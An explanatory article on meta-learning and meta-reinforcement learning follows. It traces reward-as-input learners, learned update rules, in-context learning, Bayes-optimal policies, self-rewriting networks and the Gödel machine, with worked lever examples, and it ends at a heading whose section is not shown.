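# Meta-learning and whether learners that take reward as input can improve their own learning

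## Reward, learning rules and learning to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the part of machine learning in which researchers train or search for a learning procedure and judge it by how well it learns. Ordinary machine learning produces a system that does one thing well, such as telling cats from dogs. Meta-learning aims to produce a system that can master a new task from a few examples because it was trained on many tasks of the same family. Some researchers hope that a machine that acquires a better way of learning could use it to acquire a better one still, and people have proposed such machines since 1987. One old idea among these proposals is that a learner must receive its reward as an input before it can invent better ways of using it.

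The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. An episode is a stretch of interaction with a definite end, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible before that end. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The actions are steering, speed and braking, and each race is an episode. The reward is 1 for reaching the finish and 0 otherwise, discounted so that finishing sooner counts for more.

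In most current systems the policy is a neural network, whose weights and memory can both change. The weights, which are the numbers on the network's connections, usually change slowly and only during training, while the memory changes at every step. A recurrent network feeds its internal activity back into itself, and that activity is its memory. In a language model, the memory includes the text of the prompt. An update rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes in the learner, and people usually write it by hand. When behaviour improves within a run while the weights stay fixed, researchers call this in-context learning.

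### The two roles of reward

In a textbook reinforcement learner, the network takes in an observation and outputs an action, and only the training algorithm outside the network receives the reward. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. For a chess network, the observations are board positions and the rewards are wins and losses. If the reward were switched off after training, the network would play exactly as before.

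The alternative is to make the reward part of the observation. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, did this while also using reward in the usual way. At each step their recurrent network received its last action and the reward that followed, and a standard algorithm used the same reward to tune the network's weights. They then froze the weights, and the network still learned when given new tasks. The changes in its memory amounted to a second learning procedure, which can differ greatly from the one that trained it. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, built a very similar system and called the procedure that trains the weights "slow" and the one that runs in the network's activations "fast".

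An agent facing a new task from a family takes reward as input because it does not know the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to actions. The rewards it samples are its evidence about that rule. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the observation as the current state plus the previous action and the previous reward. It notes that other work on partly hidden environments leaves the reward out.

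### Ten pulls on two levers

Suppose a machine has two levers, and their appearance doesn't show which is which. One gives a reward of 1 at every pull and the other gives 0. A fair coin toss before each episode decides which lever gives the reward, and the assignment then holds for ten pulls.

A learner that cannot see the reward, or any other clue to the payout, averages 5 whatever it does, because each lever it pulls has a ½ probability of being the one that pays 10. A bigger memory or longer training would not change this average. If the learner always pulls the left lever, it gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half. If it alternates, it gets exactly 5.

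A learner that sees the reward can average a total of 9.5 over ten pulls. Its first pull is a guess, worth ½ on average. If that lever gives a reward, the learner stays with it, and otherwise it switches, so it collects 1 on each of the remaining nine pulls. No learner can average more, because no information comes before the first pull. Working out the formal optimum takes much more mathematics when levers give a reward only some of the time.

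In the inner loop, which runs within the ten pulls, each reward changes the memory and so the choice of lever. The outer loop runs across thousands of episodes and adjusts the weights to raise the total over ten pulls. At the start the weights are random, and the network makes no use of its reward input and scores about 5. Partway through training it might try each lever once and settle on the one that paid, which earns 1 from the two trials and 8 afterwards, or 9 in all. The last half point comes from skipping the second trial, because in this family of tasks one lever's result reveals the other's. The outer loop has built this fact about the task distribution (the set of tasks and their frequencies) into the learner. Wang and colleagues trained networks on levers linked this way, with payout probabilities that always sum to 1, and they point out that standard algorithms for such problems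 are not designed to exploit the link.

Beck and colleagues put the two loops into symbols. A reinforcement learning algorithm is a function f that takes the data D gathered so far and returns the settings φ of a policy, so that φ = f_θ(D). Computing φ is the inner loop. The outer loop looks for the θ that maximises

J(θ) = E[ total return over the episodes that count ],

where the average runs over tasks drawn from the task distribution and over what happens in each. With the levers, θ stands for the network's weights, D for the pulls and payments so far, and φ for the state of memory that fixes the next pull. Every pull counts here. Where an engineer allows some free practice first, the best learned strategy can take more risks in exploring.

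Neither loop has to take the form it has in these examples. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a learner with many small recurrent units, each of which receives the previous reward. Its outer loop is an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the parameters and moves towards those that score well. The inner loop can also sit outside the network. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) applies the scheme to language-model agents. Its inner loop revises a worker's harness, the software around the model, for a set number of rounds on one task. Its outer loop revises the blueprint for those revisions, and success is measured by how fast the inner loop brings a worker to high performance.

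### What a learner has to see

The blind network would score above 5 if an outside algorithm changed its weights after every pull. The reward would then affect the network through its weights, and the system as a whole would learn within the episode. But the engineer would have supplied the learning rule, and nothing the network computed could improve it.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber claims in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020) that if a neural network receives neither its rewards nor its errors as input, it cannot improve how it uses them in learning algorithms it invents. He traces the idea to his 1990 work. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, he used dedicated input units, which he called pain and pleasure units, to report reinforcement to a recurrent control network. Training adjusted the network's weights to bring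 those units to fixed desired values, so the network already both received reward as input and was trained on it.

The claim is close to a logical truth, but it depends on what counts as seeing the reward. A learner without reward input could still score 10 if a lamp lit up over the rewarded lever. Reward ablations, tests in which researchers remove, randomise or reverse only the reward input, support this. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance on all their lever tasks, which offered no other clue. *MAMBA* (2024) reports a drop in return from 156.2 to 11.5 on a task called Rooms-3, because the agent could not tell tasks apart without reward. The effect was milder in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where removing the previous reward clearly weakened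 adaptation on a simulated running robot but did not abolish it, as one would expect if other data still carried some information about the task.

The claim is also limited to what the network itself can learn to do with reward. A separate program could search for a better update rule and apply it to a network that receives no reward.

A network needs reward as an input to learn from it within an episode, but having that input doesn't guarantee learning. The network's weights may ignore the reward, in which case it scores 5, the same as a network without the input. Or the tasks may give it nothing to learn. If the left lever always gave the reward, the outer loop would train the network to pull left and score a perfect 10, without any learning inside an episode. Schmidhuber's early experiments with pain units trained controllers to imitate a flip-flop circuit and to balance a pole. These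 tasks test control and leave open whether the controllers had acquired a way of learning. His later paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* describes a network with special inputs for its errors and the means to read and change all of its own weights. He presented it as a thought experiment showing that such a network is possible in principle, and listed its drawbacks as heavy computation and many local minima (settings that no small change improves, though better ones exist elsewhere).

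### Four claims to keep apart

Discussions of self-improving machines tend to slide between four claims, each of which asks for more than the one before:

1. A system learns from reward it sees.
2. An outer loop makes that learning better.
3. The system's own changes make it better at improving systems. This is improver gain, the improver being whatever part proposes or makes the changes.
4. Those gains grow over successive rounds. This is compounding.

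Writers use "meta-learning" to mean different things. Wang and colleagues use it for a network whose weights an outside algorithm has tuned. Schmidhuber reserves "true metalearning" for code that can modify itself in any computable way, within a framework that keeps only the useful modifications.

To establish that a network learns from the reward it sees, researchers can freeze its weights, give it a new task and check whether its score rises within the episode, then repeat the test with the reward input altered. In the lever task, the score of a learner that stays after a reward and switches after a failure drops from 9.5 to 5 if random numbers replace its reward input. If the input is reversed, the learner averages 0.5, because it leaves the rewarded lever after one pull if it starts there and never leaves the other lever if it starts on that one. Reversal is the more informative test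 because any network might do worse without a familiar input, but a score well below chance means that the reward was guiding its choices.

To show what the outer loop contributes, an experiment has to compare learners on tasks that neither met in training. A higher final score isn't enough, since the trained system may simply start with better habits. Hoppmann and Scholz separate adaptation speed, which is how steeply performance improves with each step of learning, from sample efficiency, which is how much a learner learns from a given amount of data. They also treat performance outside the training distribution separately. This matters because meta-learning can reduce generality, a drawback that Beck and colleagues list along with the need for much more training data. For example, the stay-or-switch rule is perfect for the levers above, but on a pair that give a reward 80% and 20% of the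 time, it leaves the better lever after a single failure. Its long-run average is 0.68 rewards per pull, while staying with the better lever would average 0.8.

Improver gain requires a system to change itself so that the later version is better at producing successors. The experiments of Wang, Duan and their colleagues don't show this, because people wrote the outer loop and it stayed the same throughout. Rising scores are not enough evidence either, since a fixed improver applied ten times can also produce ten rounds of rising scores. Stronger evidence would be a late improver producing a better successor than an early one when both are given the same starting system and the same budget. Some experiments on code-rewriting agents have tried to make this comparison.

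Detecting compounding requires comparing at least three improvers from successive rounds on that same test. Suppose four improvers raise a common starting system's score by 10, 12, 14 and 16 points. Each improver beats the last by 2 points, so there is improver gain but no compounding. If they raised it by 10, 12, 15 and 19 points instead, the margin would grow each round, which would suggest compounding. The choice of scale still matters, because a test with a ceiling will flatten real growth, and a test whose last points come easily can make steady progress look like it is accelerating.

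The evidence on these claims comes in four kinds. Proofs establish what a learner could achieve under stated assumptions, but not whether anyone can build it. In experiments on small networks, researchers can freeze the weights, change the rewards and test on held-out tasks, but only on toy problems. Language models can receive rewards in their prompts, so researchers can test the first claim on systems that people actually use, though it is hard to rule out that the models' training already contained something like the test. Observations of AI development cover real cases, but in a working laboratory the staff, the computing power and the models all change at once, and nobody holds the starting point and the budget fixed.

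## How meta-learning methods developed from 1987

Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to let the computer find more of the update rule as well as the weights. The simplest way to distinguish their methods is by which part of learning people still fixed by hand.

### Evolving the methods of evolution

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, could already change some of its own methods. It stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems, as code that it could alter and test. But Ren, Chen and colleagues write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed the unproductive heuristics.

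Schmidhuber took EURISKO as one of his models in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He proposed, among other things, applying genetic programming to itself. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, makes altered and recombined copies of them, and retains the ones that perform best. Normally a person writes the procedures that alter and recombine the programs. In Schmidhuber's scheme those procedures are programs that also evolve, and selection favours the ones that produce good offspring. Another level of programs can evolve these procedures, a further level can evolve that one, and so on. People still had to supply the programming language, the starting programs and the measure of success.

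The thesis also describes a small programming language that could refer to itself and extend itself. Schmidhuber put pressure on it to organise itself, but conceded that the results were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference". He wrote that his computers were clearly too weak to make such cases likely in a reasonable time. Thirty years later, Schmidhuber (2017) called the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". This is compatible with his earlier concession, because he was claiming to have designed such a system, not to have demonstrated one.

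His 1990 controller, the network with pain and pleasure units, learned entirely by gradient descent, a standard, fixed learning rule that changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error. To use it, Schmidhuber had to know how a small change in an action would change the pain that followed, and the environment doesn't provide that information. He therefore trained another network to predict the controller's next inputs, including pain, and used those predictions to calculate how each weight affected the pain. In the flip-flop task, the pain unit was the controller's only information about its goal, and 20 of 30 runs found an acceptable solution within a million steps.

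In a section on meta-learning in a longer report on this work, Schmidhuber pointed out that a perfect prediction network would also predict how training changes the controller, so its activity would mirror the controller's learning. He wrote that this "comes close to the notion of learning how to learn". The networks of 1990 were far from perfect. On one pole-balancing task, the experimenters got the best results when they replaced the learned predictions with the exact equations of motion.

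### A learning rule with adjustable numbers

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues handed over a smaller piece of learning in 1991. A synaptic learning rule says how much to strengthen or weaken a connection, given what is happening at that connection. For example, a rule might say

change in weight = θ₁ × (activity before the connection × activity after it) − θ₂ × (current weight).

People would normally choose θ₁ and θ₂ by hand. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* describes how to find such numbers by gradient descent or a genetic algorithm, according to how well networks that use the rule learn their tasks. Many neurons share the same rule, so the search involves far fewer numbers than the network has weights. The group tried the approach on Boolean functions, classification tasks and a model of conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*.

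Researchers still chose the form of the rule themselves. In the example above, no setting of θ₁ and θ₂ can make the rule respond to a reward, because the formula has no reward term. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) later searched for the form as well.

Schmidhuber was meanwhile trying to build learners that could change every part of themselves. In 1991 he had one network set the weights of another, and in 1992 and 1993 he described a network that could change all of its own weights. In 1994 he proposed programs that rewrite their own learning methods, using an early version of the success-story algorithm to select which changes to keep.

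### Many tasks, and an endless chain

Thrun and Pratt (1998) edited a book on the subject, *Learning to Learn*, in which they distinguished two levels of learning. A base-level learner looks for the right answer within a fixed hypothesis space, which is the set of all answers it can give. If that set contains only straight lines, the learner will fit a straight line to any data. A meta-level learner uses many tasks to work out what kind of hypothesis space suits them.

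In his chapter of *Lifelong Learning Algorithms*, Thrun (1998) tested several ways of carrying knowledge from one object-recognition task to the next. With little training data, they were all consistently more accurate on new examples than comparable methods that learned each task alone. Jonathan Baxter, another contributor to the book, later proved under certain assumptions that a learner needs fewer examples of each task as it sees more tasks.

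Vilalta and Drissi (2002), in *A Perspective View and Survey of Meta-Learning*, pointed out that a meta-learner can change the assumptions of the learner below it, but its own assumptions stay fixed. A meta-meta-learner could change those, but then its own assumptions would be fixed. Vilalta and Drissi called on researchers to find a way to stop this "apparently infinite chain". Schmidhuber's self-modifying programs were one attempt, because a system that can rewrite all of itself needs no further level above it.

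### Who came first

Much of this early history comes from Schmidhuber or people close to him, and he is a co-author of the survey by Ren and colleagues. Vilalta and Drissi's survey, which comes from outside his circle, emphasizes other work. Its early examples are STABB (1986), which built new features out of old ones when it needed them to express a better answer, and VBMS (1987), which learned to pick a learning algorithm to suit the properties of a task. They mention Schmidhuber in their closing discussion, among several researchers who see no fundamental difference between learning and meta-learning.

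The disagreement is mostly about what counts as meta-learning. Vanschoren's *Meta-Learning* defines it as observing how different machine learning approaches perform on many tasks and learning from this to master new tasks faster. VBMS fits that definition well. It does not meet Schmidhuber's stricter definition, because it chose among algorithms that people had written rather than modifying its own code. Schmidhuber's thesis is arguably the first concrete proposal of the stricter kind. The mathematician I. J. Good had discussed machines that design better machines in 1965, but he gave no algorithm. EURISKO did rewrite its own heuristics, but it left much of the judging to a person.

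### Learning with fixed weights

Evolutionary search becomes impractical when a learner has thousands of adjustable parameters. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) wanted to use gradient descent instead, which requires a learner whose output varies smoothly with its parameters. The output of an ordinary computer program doesn't vary smoothly, since changing one symbol may change everything or nothing. But a large enough recurrent network can imitate any program, and its output varies smoothly with its weights. The team started from the idea that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning algorithm, though a very poor one, and that gradient descent might improve it. Conwell and Neil Cotter had argued in 1990 that a network can learn with its weights fixed if signals circulating in its loops store what it has learned.

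The training data consisted of sequences, each from a different function f. At step j the network received a new input x(j) and the correct output for the previous input, y(j−1) = f(x(j−1)). It then had to output y(j). The delay was needed because a network given y(j) could just copy it. The network could use y(j−1) to work out the error in its last output and improve the next one. The outer loop penalised errors at every step, including the first few steps of each new function, so the best-scoring weights were those that made the network learn quickly.

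Only the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with memory cells, succeeded. Each cell passes its value back to itself undiminished, and gates learn when to let new information in. The team had a theoretical reason to expect this result, because every example of a function is equally informative about it, so a good memory should not let the early ones fade. They compared designs on 14 of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. The LSTM's mean squared error on test sequences was 0.038, while another recurrent network scored 0.21. A network that always answered ½ would score 0.25, so the other network had learned almost nothing.

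The hardest test used quadratic functions of two variables,

y = ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂ + dx₁ + ex₂ + f,

with the six coefficients drawn at random between −1 and 1 and the result rescaled to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The team trained an LSTM with 5,373 weights on 128 of these functions. With its weights fixed, it then learned a new function from about 35 examples. Its mean squared error was 0.00068 on test functions and 0.00061 on the training functions, so it had not just memorised the 128.

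The network needed 35 examples to approximate a function that six well-placed examples determine exactly. Someone who knew the formula could use those six to solve for the coefficients, but the network had to learn from data what the functions had in common. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no other iterative method with comparable performance.

In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (2001), Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell looked inside their trained networks. The one that learned Boolean functions had given each of the 16 functions its own four-digit binary code. Another, trained on functions with three parameters, kept three continuous values in its memory. The network trained on quadratic functions produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the step number. The team believed the network used this signal to give early errors more influence, which resembles engineers'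 practice of starting with large learning steps and then reducing them.

The outer loop's goal also shaped the kind of learner it produced. The team trained networks on either 64 or 1,000 examples per function. The 64-example network learned a function in about 10 steps, while the 1,000-example network took about 50 but ended up more accurate. Early mistakes contribute less to the total error in longer sequences.

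People still chose the network design, the family of functions and the outer loop. The test functions came from the same family as the training functions, so the experiment did not test how well the network would learn functions outside it, such as cubic ones.

### From answers to rewards

In 2016 Wang, Duan and their colleagues kept this arrangement but replaced the previous correct answer with the previous action and its reward.

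Learning is harder when the feedback is a reward instead of the correct answer. If a network outputs 0.3 and then receives the correct answer, 0.7, it can calculate its error, but a network that pulls a lever and gets nothing learns only that this lever failed. Even that is useful only if the network has a record of which lever it pulled. It also has to choose which levers to try, since it learns nothing directly about those it never pulls. The outer loop therefore has to find a way to explore as well as a way to use feedback. Beck and colleagues found that a large part of the research on meta-reinforcement learning appeared after 2016.

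### Improving on gradient descent

Other researchers kept gradient descent in the inner loop and trained something around it. In its plainest form, gradient descent changes the weights w by the rule

w ← w − αg,

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is a step size that a person chooses. A learned optimiser replaces −αg with the output of a trained function, often a small neural network, which receives g as input. The outer loop adjusts this function until the networks it trains improve quickly. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues built one in 2016, and others soon followed. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, a doctoral thesis that Schmidhuber supervised, points out the limitation of this approach. The main information about how to change the weights arrives ready-made in the gradient, so the outer loop has no need to discover it and may miss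 quite different ways of learning.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the starting weights and keeps the update rule fixed. Suppose a learner with a single weight w may face either of two tasks, one with error (w − 2)² and the other with error 2(w − 10)², and takes one step of gradient descent with step size α = 0.25. The starting point with the lowest total error before any learning is 7⅓. From there, one step solves the second task exactly but leaves an error of about 7.1 on the first. If the learner starts at 2 instead, it has already solved the first task, and one step takes it to exactly 10 on the second. MAML's outer loop finds starting points like this by minimizing the error after the step. In principle the method can express many kinds of learning, but in practice, as Kirsch reports, it mostly finds features that are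 useful on every task and reuses them.

### In-context learning in language models

Researchers next noticed meta-learning in large language models, which they had built for another purpose and trained to predict the next piece of text. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their model GPT-3 often did a task better when the prompt contained a few worked examples, although its weights did not change. Ordinary text had supplied the task distribution without anyone designing it, and training to predict text had served as the outer loop.

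Kirsch treats in-context learning as the same mechanism as in the recurrent networks of 2001 and 2016. He describes an in-context learner as a function that takes a set of example pairs (x, y) and a new input x′ and returns a prediction y′. However good its predictions are, it counts as a learning algorithm only if they improve as the set of examples grows. Unlike the LSTM's memory, the memory of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, grows with the length of the prompt. Because the examples include correct answers, this form of in-context learning is closer to the 2001 experiment than to those of 2016.

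### From built-in structure to data

In all the methods since 2001 described here, people still write the outer loop. Kirsch argues that meta-learning is still useful because the outer loop can be simple and even wasteful, provided that the learning algorithm it finds works on many later problems. He arranges the methods by how much structure people build into the inner loop.

The more structured methods use gradient descent on new tasks. They include learned optimisers, MAML and methods that learn the objective that gradient descent optimises. These methods build in much of what people already know about learning, which helps them on unfamiliar tasks, and some objectives learned on toy problems have also worked on Atari games. However, the outer loop can't replace the parts that people fixed in advance, even if something better exists.

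Other networks have no built-in gradient step but have some structure in their wiring. One example is a learner made of many small recurrent units that share their parameters. Sharing makes it harder for the network to tie what it learns to a particular input or action.

The methods with the least built-in structure give feedback to a plain recurrent network or transformer, which must learn how to use it. Such a network can express learning procedures that no one has thought of, and it can adapt within a few steps. But what it learns depends heavily on its training tasks. In Kirsch's experiments, transformers trained on few tasks memorised them. With more tasks, they learned to recognise which familiar task they were facing. They began to learn tasks unlike those in training only when they had many more training tasks and a large memory.

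## What can be proved about reward-fed and self-rewriting learners

For a given family of tasks there is a best possible learner, and no network can do better, even if it invents its own way of learning. This mathematical limit applies both to networks that keep their weights fixed and to networks that rewrite them. There are also proofs about programs that rewrite all of their own code, but they rest on much stronger assumptions.

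### The best learner for a family of tasks

Write M for a task, p(M) for its frequency in the task distribution, and h for the learner's history, meaning every observation, action and reward so far. A policy π turns each history into a probability for each action, π(a | h). The outer loop's objective then becomes

J(π) = Σ_M p(M) × E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | π, M ],

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards in an episode of T steps. Only π appears here because, as Beck and colleagues note, one can view a learning algorithm and the policies it produces as a single rule that goes from histories to actions.

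The task affects the rewards, but the policy does not receive M as an input. If two tasks have produced the same history so far, the learner has to act the same way in both. The best action after a history h is therefore the one that does best on average across all the tasks that could have produced h, weighted by how probable each of them now is. By Bayes' rule, those weights are

p(M | h) ∝ p(M) × (the probability that M would respond to the learner's actions as it did).

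The learner's own action probabilities drop out, because they are the same in every task. Now let V(h) be the most that a learner can expect to collect from history h onwards. Then

V(h) = max over a of Σ_M p(M | h) × E[ r + V(h′) | M, h, a ],

where h′ is the history one step later and V is zero after the last step. Anyone with enough computing power could start at the last step and work backwards to find the best action for every history. The result is the Bayes-optimal policy, and no learner with the same information can average more. It also explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, because V(h′) already includes the benefit of whatever the learner finds out.

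Michael Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis studied ways of computing such policies for problems he called Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes. In this formulation, the learner's current beliefs about the task become part of the state, so the policy needs only the visible state and those beliefs, not the full history. For example, ten pulls on two levers that each either pay or don't can produce 4¹⁰ different histories (about a million). If each lever pays with a fixed probability, only the numbers of wins and losses on each lever matter, and these have 286 possible combinations.

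### Two levers and two pulls

The smallest interesting case has two levers, and the learner gets two pulls per episode. Each lever gives a reward of 1 with its own probability and 0 otherwise. The two probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of an episode, then stay fixed.

Its first pull is worth ½. After n pulls of a lever with s successes, the expected payout of that lever is (s + 1)/(n + 2), a standard formula that Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use for tosses of a coin with unknown bias. A success therefore raises the lever's expected payout to ⅔, and the learner should stay. A failure lowers it to ⅓, and the learner should switch to the untried lever, which is still worth ½. The total is

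½ + (½ × ⅔) + (½ × ½) = 13/12.

A learner that cannot see the reward averages ½ per pull whatever it does, or 1 in total over both pulls. Seeing the reward adds only 1/12 here, far less than in the earlier example with ten pulls, because one observed reward is weak evidence and only one pull remains to use it on.

The number of pulls can change which action is best. Suppose one of the two levers is known to give a reward with probability 0.55. With a single pull, the learner should choose that lever, since the unknown one has an expected reward of only 0.5. With two pulls, it should try the unknown lever first, then stay with it if it gives a reward and switch to the known lever if it doesn't. This yields an average total of 0.5 + (½ × ⅔) + (½ × 0.55), or about 1.108, compared with 1.1 for pulling the known lever twice. A learner optimized for a single pull would therefore choose the wrong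 lever first when it has two pulls.

### How training arrives at the Bayesian answer

Computing the optimal policy directly is intractable for most families of tasks, but Ortega and colleagues explain why ordinary training approaches it. Suppose a network is trained to predict coin tosses. In each training run, the computer picks a bias at random, hides it from the network and generates a sequence of tosses. Across all the runs that begin with heads, the next toss is heads ⅔ of the time, because coins biased towards heads are over-represented in those runs. A network that minimises its average prediction error must therefore output ⅔ after one head, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule".

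They also trained a network with 20 LSTM cells on coins of unknown bias, using 1,000 batches of 100 sequences of ten tosses. In theory, such a predictor needs to remember only the number of heads and tails, so heads-then-tails should leave it in the same state as tails-then-heads. A plot of the network's memory states closely resembled the grid this theory predicts.

A Bayesian predictor that starts without knowing the task M has a total error at most −log₂ p(M) bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the beginning, however long the sequence. With eight equally common tasks, the limit is 3 bits. The limit is higher for rarer tasks, and there is no guarantee for a task with p(M) = 0.

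When the feedback is reward, the learner's own policy determines which data it gets, and that policy is poor at the start of training. Ortega and colleagues describe two approaches. The first is to train the network to predict what an expert would do, which requires experts who can supply the best action for every training task. This produces Thompson sampling, in which the learner chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best. Thompson sampling is good but not optimal. On the two levers it averages 37/36, which is a third of the possible gain over a blind learner. The second approach is to train directly on reward, with a lot of random exploration at first and less later. If training succeeds completely, this reaches the optimum of 13/12.

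The argument applies to transformers as well as recurrent networks, because a transformer that can read its whole history also maps histories to actions and so has the same optimum. In 2023 Jonathan Lee and colleagues trained transformers to predict the best action from a record of interactions with an unfamiliar task, and proved that under certain assumptions the result behaves like Thompson sampling. The same year, Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei proved that transformers can closely approximate several hand-written methods for balancing exploration against reward. Whether training reaches the optimum has to be tested by experiment. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports a close match on simple prediction and lever tasks.

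Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the best solution. The network must be able to represent that solution, and its memory must be large enough to hold what matters about the past. They also note that the network's behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well it happens to generalise.

### Outside the training family

Behaviour that is Bayes-optimal for one family of tasks can be harmful in another. Suppose the learner that is optimal for the two levers above is given a new pair, where each lever holds a single prize that comes out on its first or second pull with equal probability. A success then means that the lever is empty, and a failure means that its next pull will certainly give the prize. The trained learner chooses wrongly in both cases. It stays after a success and gets nothing, and it switches after a failure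 and gets ½ instead of 1. Its average total is ¾, so it does worse with its reward input than a blind learner does without one, which gets 1. The best learner for these levers gets 1¼.

One can still prove something about new families if they are close enough to the old one. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives an upper limit on how far a learner's average score can fall between its training tasks and its test tasks. One part of that limit is

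√(2D) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and D measures how much the two families differ in their starting states, their dynamics and their rewards. Training on more tasks from the old family does not shrink this part. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no policy can collect more than 10, and the formula already gives 10 when D is only 0.5. At that point the guarantee is compatible with a fall from a perfect score to zero. The learner might still do well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

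### A network that rewrites its own weights

In all of this the weights stay fixed while the learner learns. Schmidhuber dropped that restriction in his 1993 paper on the self-referential weight matrix. Every connection in his network has an address in binary digits, so a network with 1,000 connections needs ten digits. Ten output units spell out the address of a weight that the network wants to read, and one step later a special input unit shows the value of that weight. Another ten output units spell out the address of a weight to change, and one more, called Δ, sets the size of the change:

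w(t + 1) = w(t) + Δ(t) × g(squared distance between the address of w and the address on the output units).

The function g is 1 at distance zero and drops quickly to almost nothing, so only the weight at the chosen address changes noticeably. The connections that do the addressing have addresses too, so the network can change how it changes its weights. Its error inputs are the differences between the desired and actual outputs. Each outside input stays in place for several steps so the network has time to read and rewrite its weights before the next one arrives.

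The design still has an outer loop. After each training sequence, gradient descent adjusts the network's starting weights, and the network makes its own changes from there. To compute this adjustment, the outer algorithm has to track how every current weight depends on every starting weight, which takes a trillion numbers for a network with a million connections.

This version learns from errors. A companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1993), refers to a separate version that learns from reinforcement. The paper leaves experiments for the future.

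### What self-rewriting adds

Almost thirty years later, *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) proved two simple facts about all networks of this kind.

A network that updates all of its variables must use some of them more than once. Suppose the network calculates N new values from its N current ones, and each new value depends on at least one current value. If any new value depends on two, the N calculations need at least N + 1 inputs in total. Only N values are available, so the network must use at least one of them more than once. It can avoid this only if every variable develops separately from all the others, in which case they do not form a connected network.

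This is a practical constraint because networks have far more weights than activations. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, but only 2,000 activations to control them. One solution is to multiply every number in one list of 1,000 by every number in another, which gives a million weight changes at once. These changes can't all be set independently, because only 2,000 numbers determine them. The 1993 design instead uses the same few output units for every weight, so it changes roughly one weight at a time.

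Kirsch and Schmidhuber's other result is that a network with fixed weights and enough memory can do whatever a self-rewriting network does. For any self-rewriting network, one can build a larger network whose memory can store all of the first network's variables, including its weights. The larger network's own weights are set so that at each step it computes the first network's output and updated variables, then gives that output and stores the updates. The two networks produce the same outputs for any sequence of inputs, so someone who saw only the inputs and outputs couldn't tell which one changes its weights. For example, if the first network has a single weight w, outputs w × x and then adds 0.1 × error × x to w, the second keeps w in memory and does the same calculations.

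The converse is easier. A network with memory is just a self-rewriting network that happens to leave some of its variables alone.

Rewriting its own weights therefore gives a network no extra expressive power when an outer optimiser sets the starting values. A network with memory can already learn, improve how it learns, and improve how it does that, all without changing a weight. Rewriting also cannot raise a network's average on the two levers above the Bayesian ceiling of 13/12, which is the most the information allows.

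The equivalence assumes that the memory network can be as large as necessary. A network that imitates another has to store all of the other's weights and also do its calculations, so it may be much bigger. Either design may also be easier to train than the other. The equivalence also depends on an outer optimiser to choose the memory network's fixed weights. This is why Kirsch and Schmidhuber use a self-rewriting network for their own method, fitness monotonic execution, which gives more running time to self-modified versions that score better.

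### The Gödel machine

Both kinds of network normally rely on an outer loop that a person wrote. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with no fixed learning algorithm. It can rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with two subprograms. One of them deals with the environment, and can be any ordinary reinforcement learner. The other searches for proofs. Reward reaches the machine as an input, and its utility u is the total reward that it can expect between now and the end of its life, given its current state and that of the environment. Its programmers also supply axioms, which are statements that the searcher may take for granted. They describe

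- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware,
- which inputs count as reward, and what computations and actions cost,
- how the environment may respond,
- the machine's own starting code,
- the utility function, and
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and logic.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher tries out many small programs that build proofs line by line. These programs can add only axioms, consequences of earlier lines, and records of what the machine's own memory contains, so no invalid step can get in.
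2. A proof-building program can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's code.
3. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has the form "at time t, running this rewrite has higher utility than keeping the present code".
4. If it is, and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite at t. The rewrite may replace everything in the software, including the searcher, the checking routine and the axioms.

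### In what sense the rewrites are optimal

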